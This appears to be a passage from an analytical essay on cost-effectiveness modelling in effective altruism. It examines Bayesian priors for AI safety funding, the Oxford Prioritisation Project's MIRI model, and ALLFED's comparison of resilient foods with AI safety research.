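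Dickens (2016) explained in *On Priors* that the prior covers the interventions he might be tempted to support, which excludes most of the useless things a person could do. He set the median at 1 because he guessed that GiveDirectly is about typical of that set, and he admitted that this was arbitrary.

He entered an 80% interval for each uncertain input and combined these into an estimate, *X*, with uncertainty *s*, measured in orders of magnitude. If *s* is 1, the estimate is typically off by about a factor of ten. He put *s* at 0.1 for GiveDirectly, 0.3 for the bed-net charity Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), 0.8 for campaigns to improve the lives of farmed animals, and 2.0 for AI safety.

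If the prior and the error are both lognormal, the adjustment is Karnofsky's weighted average from 2011, applied to logarithms. With σ for the width of the prior, also in orders of magnitude, and a prior median of 1,

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{posterior median} = X^{w}, \qquad \text{posterior mean} = X^{w} \times 10^{\,1.15\,w s^2}.$$

The exponent *w* is the share of the estimate's orders of magnitude that remains in the posterior median. With σ at 0.5, *w* for AMF is 0.25 ÷ 0.34, or 0.74, which reduces the estimate *X* from 11 to a posterior median of 5.8. For AI safety, *w* is only 0.25 ÷ 4.25, or 0.059. Dickens's estimate for AI safety was 10⁴⁰ because it counted a vast future. Its 40 orders of magnitude shrink to 2.35, which gives a posterior median of 225.

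When *s* is much larger than σ, *w* is roughly σ²/*s*², so doubling the width of the prior nearly quadruples the number of orders of magnitude that remain. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 changes the 225 to 100 million, and raising it to 1.5 changes it to 250 trillion.

Dickens chose σ by working backwards from a comparison he felt able to judge. GiveWell then estimated that AMF was 11 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, but the evidence for GiveDirectly was stronger, so he considered $1 to AMF worth perhaps $6 to $8 to GiveDirectly. His model gives a ratio of 5.8 with a σ of 0.5 and 9.0 with a σ of 1. He acknowledged that choosing parameters for their results is somewhat circular, but argued that a model fitted to cases where we have good intuitions can guide us in cases where we have none.

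The prior is fitted to a comparison with AMF that concerns a single order of magnitude, but the model then applies it across forty. The range of $6 to $8 doesn't even determine σ closely. Solving the formula for $6 and $8 gives σ values of 0.52 and 0.77, and the posterior median for AI safety rises from about 310 at the lower value to about 130,000 at the higher.

The other width, *s*, is just as hard to estimate. Dickens had first used values about twice as high, including 4 for AI safety, then decided that he had counted his scepticism twice, once by widening the estimates and again through the prior. Kaas had warned about this mistake. With *s* at 4, the posterior median for AI safety would have been about 4, so correcting the mistake raised the median more than fiftyfold.

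### Lognormal or Pareto

Dickens also had to choose the prior's shape, and he considered a Pareto distribution and a lognormal. The Pareto is a power law, like the one in Kaas's example, so once values are large, each further doubling makes an intervention rarer by the same factor. Under a lognormal, that factor keeps growing, so extreme values become scarce much faster.

He couldn't think of a process that would make charitable interventions follow a Pareto distribution, although he found the constant factor intuitively appealing, and city populations and personal fortunes follow one. If an action's effects multiply as they spread, the result tends towards a lognormal. He set aside a model in which the effects add up, which would give a bell curve, because it described all possible actions, including many that no one would seriously propose.

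Dickens considered basing the prior on data from the Disease Control Priorities Project, which estimates what health interventions cost per disability-adjusted life-year, a unit that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. He plotted the estimates and found that they ran from about $1 to $10,000 and looked roughly lognormal. He decided against using them because the set was small, covered only global health, and included only interventions that had attracted enough attention to be evaluated. The estimates themselves might also be wrong. He thought a proper data set would take a team of researchers several years to build.

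Even good data of this kind would cover about four orders of magnitude. The two shapes can agree closely over such a range and still differ enormously beyond it, as his results illustrate:

| Prior | AMF (estimate 11) | Animal campaigns (estimate 20,000) | AI safety (estimate 10⁴⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 9.4 | 2,667 | 3.0 × 10³⁴ |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 7.7 | 186 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 6.8 | 34 | 9.4 × 10¹⁶ |
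| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 10.0 | 2,231 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.0 | 9.0 | 419 | 10⁸ |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |

A higher α means a thinner tail. The lognormal rows match the formula for the posterior median, although Dickens labelled them expected values. Using the mean instead would make the AI safety figure in the last row about 420, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

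The priors in the third and last rows give nearly the same results for ordinary charities. Under either one, a little under 2% of interventions are more than 11 times as good as GiveDirectly. For AI safety, the results differ by a factor of about 400 trillion, because a Pareto prior divides every very large estimate by the same number, which depends on α and *s* but not on the estimate. With α at 3 and *s* at 2, that number is about 10²³, which leaves 17 of the 40 orders of magnitude. A lognormal prior keeps a fixed share of the orders of magnitude, so it divides larger estimates by a larger number.

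With α at 3, the most sceptical Pareto prior Dickens tried, $1 for AI safety is worth as much as $94.2 quadrillion for GiveDirectly. That is over a thousand years of the world's economic output at the time. He preferred a lognormal prior mainly because he did not find this result plausible, though he added that this wasn't great reasoning and that he was very uncertain.

Narrowing the Pareto prior would also have fixed the problem, although he believed that no reasonable narrowing could. If we raise α to 5 and integrate numerically, using his version of the distribution, the expected value of AI safety falls to about 380 and that of AMF to 5.9, both close to what the lognormal with σ at 0.5 gives. By switching to the lognormal, he was in effect choosing how fast the tail falls, and he based that choice on the results it gave.

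Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had earlier worked at MIRI, objected in the comments under *On Priors* that a prior with a fixed shape can't be adjusted in response to evidence that the shape is wrong. He suggested mixing several candidate distributions and updating the weight on each as evidence came in. Dickens guessed that a mixture of 90% lognormal and 10% Pareto would make high estimates much more credible.

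An estimate of 10⁴⁰ is about three million times as likely under a Pareto prior with α = 3 as under a lognormal prior with σ = 0.5. Almost all of the weight therefore moves to the Pareto, and the expected value returns to about 9 × 10¹⁶, the figure Dickens had refused to accept. A donor who uses the lognormal result has to be almost certain that the lognormal is the right prior, and the arguments for it that Dickens called weak cannot justify that certainty.

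### When a higher estimate lowers the result

Dickens then built a full model, first as a spreadsheet and later as a web application, and gave different causes different prior medians. He reasoned that some groups are easier to help because powerful people neglect them. He set the median at 10 for farmed animals and 100 for effects on the far future. With his best guesses, AI safety research came out about 10,000 times as good as GiveDirectly's direct effects, and animal advocacy about 20,000 times as good.

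Before the adjustment, AI safety had looked about a hundred times better than animal advocacy, but it lost its lead because its estimate was more uncertain. To restore the lead by widening the prior, he would have had to raise σ to 3, which he thought far too high. Reducing the uncertainty about how much work AI safety requires, from 1.7 orders of magnitude to about 1, would also have restored it.

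When he set all the prior medians to 1, AI safety fell from 10,000 to 119. Shulman had complained that the method severely discounts most evidence but barely discounts the kind used to set these medians. The shrinkage formula supports his complaint. If the prior median is *m* instead of 1, the posterior median is *m*^(1−*w*) × *X*^*w*. With *w* at 0.059, the result depends far more on *m*, which reflects an opinion about which groups are neglected, than on *X*, which is calculated for a particular project. Raising *m* a hundredfold multiplies the result by 76, while raising *X* a hundredfold increases it by 31%.

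Dickens then used the model to choose a charity, and it favoured the Good Food Institute (GFI), which promotes meat substitutes. Shulman tested the model by changing single inputs. One was the number of people who would switch to cultured meat if they could buy it, with a 10th percentile of 500 million and a 90th percentile of 2 billion. He raised the 90th percentile to 6 billion, which should have increased GFI's estimated value, but the estimate for its direct effects fell from 9,375 to 1,855.

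A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a charity's estimate is 100,000, σ is 0.5, and the inputs other than the number of switchers contribute an uncertainty of 0.5. If the 90th percentile for the number of switchers goes from 2 billion to 6 billion, its median goes from 1 billion to 1.7 billion, and the estimate rises to about 173,000. But the total uncertainty also rises, from 0.55 to 0.65, which cuts *w* from 0.45 to 0.37, and the posterior median drops from about 180 to 86.

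The input's lognormal shape contributes to the problem. A lognormal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so stretching its upper end also stretches its lower end. In the example, the 1st percentile falls from 284 million people to 182 million, even though no new evidence makes the worst case look worse.

Another of Shulman's changes was enough by itself to reverse the recommendation of GFI. One input to the model was the number of people whose attitudes to animals could influence how a distant civilisation treats other minds, with a 10th percentile of 1 billion and a 90th of 2 billion. Shulman pointed out that future generations would have more control over the beings they create than people do now, and he raised the 90th percentile to 200 billion to allow for them.

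Dickens replied that a wider interval should usually lower the result, because it makes the estimate more likely to be too high, but that his model might exaggerate this effect. He didn't think his inputs for GFI's effect on the far future were as wrong as Shulman claimed, but he said he didn't really rely on them and wouldn't advise anyone else to. He had more confidence in the adjusted figures for direct effects, and suggested that readers who disliked his prior could look at the raw estimates.

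The first part of the reply is right about measurement error, which Karnofsky's formula corrects for. But an 80% interval for the number of people who would eat cultured meat describes how widely the modeller thinks the outcome might vary, and Dickens's model treated all of that spread as measurement error. If the interval reflects what the modeller believes, the expected value is the average of the distribution, and raising the 90th percentile from 2 billion to 6 billion increases it from about 1.2 billion people to 2.8 billion.

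GiveWell has since given a similar reason for not applying a separate penalty to its own estimates: most of the inputs already allow for its staff's doubts, so a further penalty would overcorrect. It would consider adjusting an estimate towards a prior for that type of programme, but only after removing the sceptical adjustments already made.

### The doomsday objection

Shulman's broader complaint was that the prior implies facts about the world. He returned to Kaas's check, the asteroid surveys. If preventing an impact would save a vast future, Dickens's prior gives such a survey almost no chance of working. If something else were about to wipe us out anyway, the survey would be worth much less, and under the same prior we could believe the astronomers who say it works. Shulman called this a "Charity Doomsday Argument", because the great value of saving the future becomes a reason to conclude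 that we can't save it, or that it won't be large.

Karnofsky had avoided the problem by comparing actions on all their consequences, because a vast future raises the value of almost every action, including cash transfers, though by different amounts. Dickens compared the total effects of AI safety with only the direct effects of GiveDirectly, which is part of why his figure of $94.2 quadrillion was so strange.

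Shulman recommended judging separately whether a project can achieve its intended change and how much that change would be worth. Data such as the success rates of research programmes and start-up companies can help answer the first question. The size of the future would then mostly cancel out when projects are compared, since it is a factor common to them all. He also suggested having different people build several models by different methods, because a narrow interval does not guarantee that an estimate will stay similar under a new approach.

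Dickens accepted that the effect on estimates about the far future was a big problem and said he didn't know how to solve it. It also seemed wrong to him to take the calculations literally, because people have often overestimated cost-effectiveness and he expected them to do so even more when the claimed effects are huge. He settled on combining the model with qualitative judgement. His reluctance is understandable, since Shulman's method still requires someone to guess a success rate for work on a danger that has not arrived. But the method applies scepticism only to the claim that deserves it, that a small group can change what happens.

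### The Oxford Prioritisation Project

The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group of volunteers led by Tom Sittler, worked from January to May 2017 on finding the best use for £10,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that promotes evidence-based giving, put up the money. The group built quantitative models of four organisations:

- 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good
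- MIRI
- Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities
- StrongMinds, which treats depression in Africa

The results were in human-equivalent well-being-adjusted life-years, or HEWALYs. This unit weights each year of life by how good it is and converts animal lives into human terms, so that all four can be measured on one scale.

Three inputs account for much of the MIRI model. The first is the chance that MIRI solves its research agenda, which the model represented as a probability distribution with a mean of 18%. Some of the inputs came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the discussion of the model also mentions a figure, apparently his, of 1% progress on the agenda a year. One commenter thought 18% was reasonable and one in a million far too low, given how often researchers solve the problems they set themselves. Another saw no particular reason to pick this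 distribution over countless others.

The second input is the cost of a MIRI researcher over a whole career. According to the forum thread *Quant model for AI safety donations*, the project put this at about $1.8 million, with a lognormal distribution between $1 million and $3 million. The third input is the value of the future, at roughly 10¹⁷ person-years. A reader found no justification for this number and asked what would happen if it were 10¹¹ or 10⁵⁰.

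These and the remaining inputs gave MIRI a mean of 2,053,690,000 HEWALYs per $10,000. If a person-year is worth about one HEWALY, $10,000 buys about one chance in 49 million of saving the future, and a research career at $1.8 million buys about one chance in 270,000. Neither figure looks absurd. Most of the two billion HEWALYs come from the size of the future. If we counted only the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the same chance would save a life for about $65.

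The project then applied a lognormal prior, which reduced MIRI's mean by a factor of about 11 million, to a posterior mean of 180.8 HEWALYs per $10,000. The grant went to 80,000 Hours, which ranked first at 1,038. MIRI ranked second, ahead of Animal Charity Evaluators and StrongMinds.

The result depended on the prior's scale parameter, which sets its width. If the project had set it above about 1.09, MIRI's posterior mean would have passed 1,038 and MIRI would have won. The chosen prior cut MIRI's estimate by a factor of 11 million. A slightly wider one would have cut it by a factor of less than 2 million, which was not enough to keep MIRI out of first place. The difference between these factors decided who got the money, although it was small relative to the whole adjustment.

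A simpler case shows why rankings are so sensitive to the prior's width. Suppose the prior has a median of 1, a long shot has an estimate of one billion with an uncertainty of 2 orders of magnitude, and a well-studied charity has an estimate of 100 with an uncertainty of 0.5 orders of magnitude.

| Width of the prior, σ | Orders of magnitude the long shot keeps | Long shot, posterior mean | Well-studied charity, posterior mean |
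|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 of 9 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 of 9 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 of 9 | 48 | 38 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 of 9 | 526 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 of 9 | 79,000 | 115 |
| 2.0 | 4.5 of 9 | 6.3 million | 142 |

The two charities have equal estimated value when σ is about 0.71. If σ is 0.5, about two thirds of all interventions lie within a factor of 3.2 of the median, and if it is 0.75, they lie within a factor of 5.6. To know which charity to fund, a donor would have to know which of these spreads is closer to the truth for a collection of interventions that nobody has listed. The well-studied charity's estimated value changes much less with σ than the other's, because most of what we believe about it comes from its own evidence.

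Changing the raw inputs, by contrast, hardly affects MIRI's rank before the adjustment. If its chance of solving the agenda were one in a million instead of 18%, its unadjusted mean would still be about 11,000 HEWALYs per $10,000. If the future held 10¹¹ person-years instead of 10¹⁷, the mean would be about 2,000. Both exceed 1,038, the figure for the organisation that won the grant. An unadjusted comparison would therefore have favoured MIRI under almost any inputs, while the result of the adjusted comparison depended on the width of the prior.

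### Whether the cut was reasonable

A reader commenting on *Four quantitative models aggregation and final decision*, the post that announced the result, was puzzled that the prior could cancel the case for MIRI. The reader argued that someone who had never thought about extinction might reasonably consider AMF the best option, but should suspect they had been looking in the wrong place once they learned how much extinction would destroy. Under the project's method, learning this made little difference.

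With the values Dickens used for AI safety, a future 1,000 times larger raises the posterior by only 50%. If the discovery also makes the estimate more uncertain, the posterior can fall. The doomsday objection is especially strong here. Explaining MIRI's adjusted score by the size of the future alone would mean reducing 10¹⁷ person-years to about 9 billion, which the population of 2017 would live through in about 14 months. Explaining it by MIRI's effectiveness alone would mean believing that $10,000 buys one chance in 550 trillion of saving the future. It's hard to see what the team could have learned about MIRI that would justify either belief.

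Part of the 11-million-fold cut has a more innocent explanation, because the two billion was a mean, and the extreme upper tail can supply most of a mean. If MIRI's estimate was lognormal with an uncertainty of 2 orders of magnitude, its mean was about 40,000 times its median, which would then be about 51,000 HEWALYs per $10,000. Reducing that median to 180.8 means dividing it by about 280, which a sceptic might well defend. The full cut therefore combines a fairly ordinary doubt about the central estimate with a refusal to count the tail, and a donor could accept the first without the second.

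The prior also did not correct for what the models left out. One reader noted that the 80,000 Hours model counted only new donations through Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and took its numbers from 80,000 Hours itself. The model did not count people whom the advice had moved from one cause to another. The winning score for 80,000 Hours was therefore an incomplete estimate of a different kind, and its omissions might easily matter more than the gap between 1,038 and 180.8.

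Readers suggested choosing the prior that would have best predicted impact in earlier years. This could work for charities whose impact we can observe. But as one reader pointed out, ten years later we might know what MIRI had published and still not know whether its funding had come at the expense of more fruitful research, or how valuable the far future would be.

### What the project made of its own result

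The team used the adjusted results to choose the grant, but the member who had built the MIRI model didn't think they deserved that much trust. The member thought Dickens's way of setting the prior's median was reasonable, but that nobody had a principled way of setting its variance and that some of the inputs were highly speculative. The results could serve as a rule of thumb but should not be taken literally. When deciding whether to donate to MIRI, the member would not rely on such a model and would give much more weight to qualitative evidence. Building it had still been useful, because working through the inputs, particularly Christiano's, had made the importance of AI safety clearer.

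In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* (October 2017), Sittler and Jacob L considered the models the project's main intellectual contribution and moderately useful to others, but also "extremely speculative". The models had been built in the project's last few weeks. The project's impact had fallen short of their expectations in many areas. Sittler guessed, with low confidence, that the project had been slightly worse than no project at all, mainly because of the time it took him and the stress it caused him.

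The project chose the four organisations less systematically than it modelled them. The whole team was meant to shortlist those with the highest expected impact, but members lost interest or had health and family problems, and four of the nine had left by the end. Sittler and Jacob L then chose the shortlist themselves, partly on hunches about impact and partly for the intellectual value of modelling each organisation, and called the result a highly subjective judgement. An earlier version included the Good Food Institute, but the project found its impact too hard to understand and replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators. The formal comparison could therefore only show which of these four was best.

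The project also took a lot of work for such a small grant. Sittler estimated that he had spent about 700 hours on it and his colleague 100, or one hour for every £12.50 they gave away. One reader remarked that they could have done more good by taking paid jobs and donating the wages. A team member agreed that the grant was too small for the work, but added that choosing carefully could still matter. The team member's reason was that the models' estimates for the four organisations differed by two orders of magnitude, which supports careful choice only if those estimates are reliable.

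Even so, Sittler and Jacob L advised any group that repeated the experiment to build models from the first day. Discussions improved once people had to say which input a disagreement would change. One session of about six hours, in which the team settled the final inputs, may have achieved as much as the first few weeks combined. They found the size of the grant much less important, and thought £1,000 or £2,000 might have brought nearly all the same benefits.

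## Resilient foods compared with AI safety research: the ALLFED estimates

A peer-reviewed paper in 2022 compared AI safety research with research on growing food without sunlight. Much of the AI safety half came from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's work. Three of the paper's four authors had ties to ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which does the food research.

ALLFED studies what people could eat if conventional farming failed. After a full-scale nuclear war, smoke from burning cities might block the sun for five to ten years, but the world stores about half a year's food. "Resilient foods" need little sunlight or can grow in the cold. They include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A later review, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025), also covers the loss of infrastructure that food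 production depends on. A famine on this scale might not kill everyone, but civilisation could collapse and fail to recover, or the survivors could build worse values into powerful AI.

### What the model multiplied

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares resilient foods with AI safety research by the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar preserves. The size of the future then cancels out, as Shulman had suggested to Dickens.

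The food half comes in two versions. David Denkenberger set the inputs of the first, taking several from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg set those of the second himself. Most of the inputs are lognormal distributions, with these approximate means:

| Input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
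| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the food programme prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the food programme prevents | 30% | 30% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |

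In the survey model, multiplying the chance of each catastrophe by the loss it would cause and by the share of that loss preparedness would prevent gives an expected saving of about 0.19% of humanity's potential for each year of preparedness. Over 20 years the saving is 3.9%, which works out to a fraction of roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar spent. Sandberg's means give about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar.

Both versions also subtract some of the benefit for moral hazard, since governments with a food plan might fear nuclear war less and build more weapons. Cold War predictions of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll about tenfold, and arsenals then shrank by about 20%. The authors guessed that this reduction would lower the damage from a war by 10%, which suggests a loss of around 1% of the programme's benefit. The survey model subtracts 4% and Sandberg's 0.4%.

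The AI half draws on the Oxford project and on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute. The estimated loss from an AI catastrophe is about 5.4% of humanity's potential, a weighted average of the results of two methods. In this estimate, doubling the safety work that people would otherwise do averts another 3% of the bad outcomes. With 500 researchers in the field, that is 0.006% per researcher, and the authors multiply this by 1.4 because earlier additions achieve more. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and draws in others, for a total of 2.3 researchers. Multiplying the means gives about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per dollar, close to the one chance in 490 billion that the Oxford model implied before its prior was applied. Denkenberger and his co-authors applied no such prior to either half.

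### Two answers to the question of which is better

The paper's 90% intervals, again as shares of humanity's potential per dollar, run from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻⁹ for food in the survey model and from 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in Sandberg's. For AI safety, after the field has already spent $3 billion, the interval runs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹. The authors compared them in two ways:

| Money for resilient foods | Survey model: ratio of means | Survey model: chance food is better | Sandberg's model: ratio of means | Sandberg's model: chance food is better |
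|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The last dollar of the programme | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The rows differ because the authors assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Resilient foods had received under $1 million, so under this assumption the next dollar is worth around a hundred times as much as the hundred-millionth. Most of the difference between 6 and 400 therefore comes from the assumption of logarithmic returns.

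The survey model gives resilient foods a larger lead over AI safety in expected value than the other model does, but a smaller chance of being better. Its distribution for foods is wider, with a higher mean but more overlap with the distribution for AI safety. As with charities A and B, an option can have a high chance of being better without having a higher expected value.

Sandberg's estimates for the last dollar are an example. If both distributions are lognormal, with the widths the paper reports and a 93% chance that food is better, the mean cost-effectiveness of food is about 6.5 times that of AI safety. If the medians stay the same but the 90% interval for AI safety spans a factor of 10,000 instead of 500, the chance that food is better falls only to 86%, but AI safety now has the higher mean, by a factor of 1.3.

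The published ratios have a further weakness. In the survey model, the mean for food is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, reported as 20 times the mean for AI safety. That puts the AI safety mean at around 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹, above the top of its own 90% interval. The likely cause is the number of future safety researchers, which the model draws from a normal distribution with a 90% interval of 90 to 1,000 and then divides by. Some draws are probably close to zero, which makes each researcher appear to remove a huge part of the risk. This error would favour AI safety, since multiplying the input means instead gives a ratio of about 280 in favour of food. The paper rightly describes the probabilities as more robust than the ratios.

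Unlike the ratios, the probabilities depend on how the two halves of the comparison vary together. This is a weakness because the paper draws the halves independently, while acknowledging that a nuclear war could delay or prevent advanced AI. It also notes that such AI would end the usefulness of the food work early, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology. In Sandberg's model, cutting the useful period from 75 years to 19 would by itself erase the lead of the last dollar spent on resilient foods.

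The authors tested their result by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead. This took three inputs in the survey model and five in Sandberg's, so they called the result robust. But they ran the test on the next dollar spent, where resilient foods started out 400 or 100 times as cost-effective as AI safety, depending on the model.

Denkenberger and colleagues also warned that the 84% and the other figures cover only the uncertainty inside the model, and that doubts about predicting the far future greatly reduce their overall confidence. ALLFED omits this warning from its web summary of the paper, where it reports a confidence of "at least 84%" and concludes that resilient foods should be a top priority.

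### The authors' stake and the outside reviews

ALLFED used the comparison to raise money before a journal published it. Denkenberger built an earlier version, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, with a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and ALLFED (2018) cited its favourable result in a year-end appeal for donations.

The authors' ties to ALLFED could have done the most harm in the survey. They sent it to 32 researchers and eight replied. Four of the replies came from people affiliated with ALLFED, and two from the paper's authors. One question asked how much of a nuclear war's long-term damage ALLFED had already mitigated, which presumes it had mitigated some. The average answer was 4%, for an effort that had cost under $1 million, mostly in volunteers' time. Denkenberger and colleagues list these problems and say they probably favour resilient foods.

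The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with the AI half of the paper. Adding up the yearly losses from both kinds of food crisis gives a loss of nearly 13% of humanity's potential over 20 years. The AI half puts existential risk from all causes at 16% over a century, and AI's share at about 5%. Yet the paper describes AI as the more important risk, and says resilient foods are more cost-effective because so few people work on them.

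*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, is less favourable to ALLFED's field. It reported only 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for such a loss would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety, and concluded that AI safety deserves more money in total. ALLFED has also disclosed that a grant investigator thought its estimate of a key parameter favoured its case. ALLFED and the investigator revised the model together, and the conclusions barely changed.

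Three outside reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, scored *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest reviewer objected to using AI safety as the yardstick, because a mediocre case for resilient foods can look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety research, and the ratio would not show whether both did harm. The reviewer also questioned the logarithmic curve, because the first dollar achieves nothing if the programme has to be complete before anyone can eat. The reviewer found it absurd on its face that $86 million could remove about 40% of the impact of a nuclear war.

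The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the odds of success, but they agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They also said they wanted more money for resilient foods without taking any from AI safety. They answered the complaint that Sandberg's model was a survey of one co-author by saying that he had not seen the survey model's inputs. The reviews are a limited check, since the second reviewer had never worked on catastrophic risk and the third, a former colleague of Sandberg, declined to rate the methods.

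### Buhl's estimate

An estimate of cost-effectiveness from outside ALLFED was far lower. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 *Speedrun*, Marie Buhl considered a series of pilot projects to show that food production could expand quickly in a nuclear winter, at a total cost of $10 million to $100 million. She put the existential risk from nuclear war this century at 0.18%. She gave the pilots a 15% to 60% chance of leading governments or donors to have strong plans, and guessed that such plans would remove 5% to 30% of the risk. She estimated a cost of about $260 million for each 0.01% of existential risk removed, with a rough 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

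Buhl spent about 10 hours on the first version, then another 5 to 10 after ALLFED's staff commented. She had no background in natural science and described the last two ranges as intuition. The spreadsheet gave a different answer each time she refreshed it, sometimes a negative one, so she took the median of 11 refreshes, excluding negative results. She thought the model "likely very inaccurate" and gave it limited weight.

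Taking the middle of each of her ranges gives about $47 million per 0.01%, less than a fifth of her figure. The gap probably arises because the spreadsheet averages cost divided by effect, so a draw in which the pilots achieve almost nothing counts as extremely expensive. Averaging effect divided by cost would give such a draw almost no weight. Uncertainty makes the project look worse here, although it usually makes projects look better in this field's other models.

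ALLFED's own estimates were about 100 times more favourable than Buhl's, and she attributed most of the gap to different estimates of existential risk. She put the risk from a full-scale nuclear war at 0.12% to 2%, and left out 10% food shortfalls because she considered their risk trivial. If we lower the survey model's figure for nuclear war from 42% to 1% and drop the shortfalls, its result falls by a factor of 107. Compared with a dollar for AI safety, the average dollar for resilient foods is then worth a fifth as much, but the next dollar is still worth nearly four times as much.

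The ties to ALLFED can't explain all of this. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which the paper cites, put the loss from nuclear war at 30%, and Buhl was considering a narrower question, the effects of food shortage. But the verdict depends on a number for which guesses range from about 1% to 42%. Buhl recommended that Rethink Priorities not start a new project in the area, partly because organisations with more expertise already worked on it.

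### How a rough estimate entered a ranking

In 2026 Buhl's figure appeared in Impact List, a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected effect of their donations. According to *Introducing Impact List*, the site uses language models for most of the research behind its estimates and relies heavily on existing analyses by effective altruists. Its creator calls this process opaque and sees lack of trust as the main obstacle to the site's success.

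The site first gave ALLFED the standard figure for disaster relief. A commenter who works with ALLFED objected, and in July the creator had two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, write a separate assessment with little guidance. The AI models started from an outside report, CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, and estimated only the effects within this century. The commenter then pointed to Buhl's work as one of the outside evaluations the AI models had missed. He quoted her result and the funding bar it cleared, but not her remark that the underlying model was likely very inaccurate.

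The next version, quoted in the comments on *Introducing Impact List*, started from her figure to estimate ALLFED's effect on the long-term future. It rated a marginal donation to a resilient-food organisation at about a third of the risk reduction per dollar of her pilot programme. The stated reason was that she had modelled a large hypothetical project, and that ALLFED's other work only partly made up the difference. Her figure of $260 million per 0.01% reduction in risk equals $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction, so the adjustment implies about $7.8 million.

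The commenter argued that the adjustment should go the other way, because ALLFED has received little money and so its best opportunities remain open. The commenter added that ALLFED now plans much cheaper pilots with similar effects, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions. The argument is sensible if small projects, such as the $30,000 technology demonstration that ALLFED lists as needing funding, deliver a proportionate share of the benefit. But in Buhl's model the benefit arrives only when governments or donors have strong plans, and nobody knows how much closer one demonstration would bring them to that. The dispute is over a factor of about three in an estimate whose 70% interval spans a factor of 1,200. Averaging effect per dollar instead of cost per effect might change the estimate by more than a factor of three.

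Impact List then halved the value again for other work on surviving disasters, partly because resilient food was the only intervention of this kind with an independent estimate. The commenter noticed that the AI models had made the opposite adjustment for this century, marking down pilots because an outside estimate existed for policy work but not for them. Both adjustments took whichever work someone happened to have modelled as the standard and lowered the value of the rest.

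The commenter also thought the figures for AI safety agreed reassuringly well. Impact List put the cost of a one-in-a-million reduction in risk at $1.2 million, and the median in the ALLFED papers was $2.5 million. Buhl's $2.6 million would make food pilots about as cost-effective as AI safety by the papers' figure and half as cost-effective by Impact List's. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimates were independent, but the papers took their AI inputs largely from the Oxford project, and the language models behind Impact List draw on the same small literature.

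## Counting research years instead of lives: the Center for AI Safety's models and the value of a researcher

The estimates for MIRI and ALLFED end in lives saved or risk removed, and nobody can check the last steps towards those totals. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and runs programmes to draw people into the field, published a set of models that leave out those steps and estimate how much research a programme causes. CAIS had commissioned the models to help it choose between courses, prizes and conference events, which it could do without estimating how many people will ever live.

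The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year's work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, working at peak productivity. The definition also assumes that the work is done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI systems failing on inputs designed to fool them. A year's work that differs from this standard counts for more or less than one QARY.

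The modellers thought that estimating the effect on existential risk directly would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety. By contrast, staff can find out within a few years how many people came to an event and what they worked on afterwards. But the unit counts only research, so a programme's score doesn't rise when an official or a politician learns something from it.

### From a participant to a research year

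*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* introduces the calculation with a hypothetical programme that costs $200,000 and takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would start research in two years and continue for 58. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Each student produces an average of 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, research years. The ten together produce 11.6 for $200,000, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

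The full models let each of these constants vary:

$$\text{QARYs per participant} = s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\, v(t)\, q(t)\, d(t)\, k(t)\; dt$$

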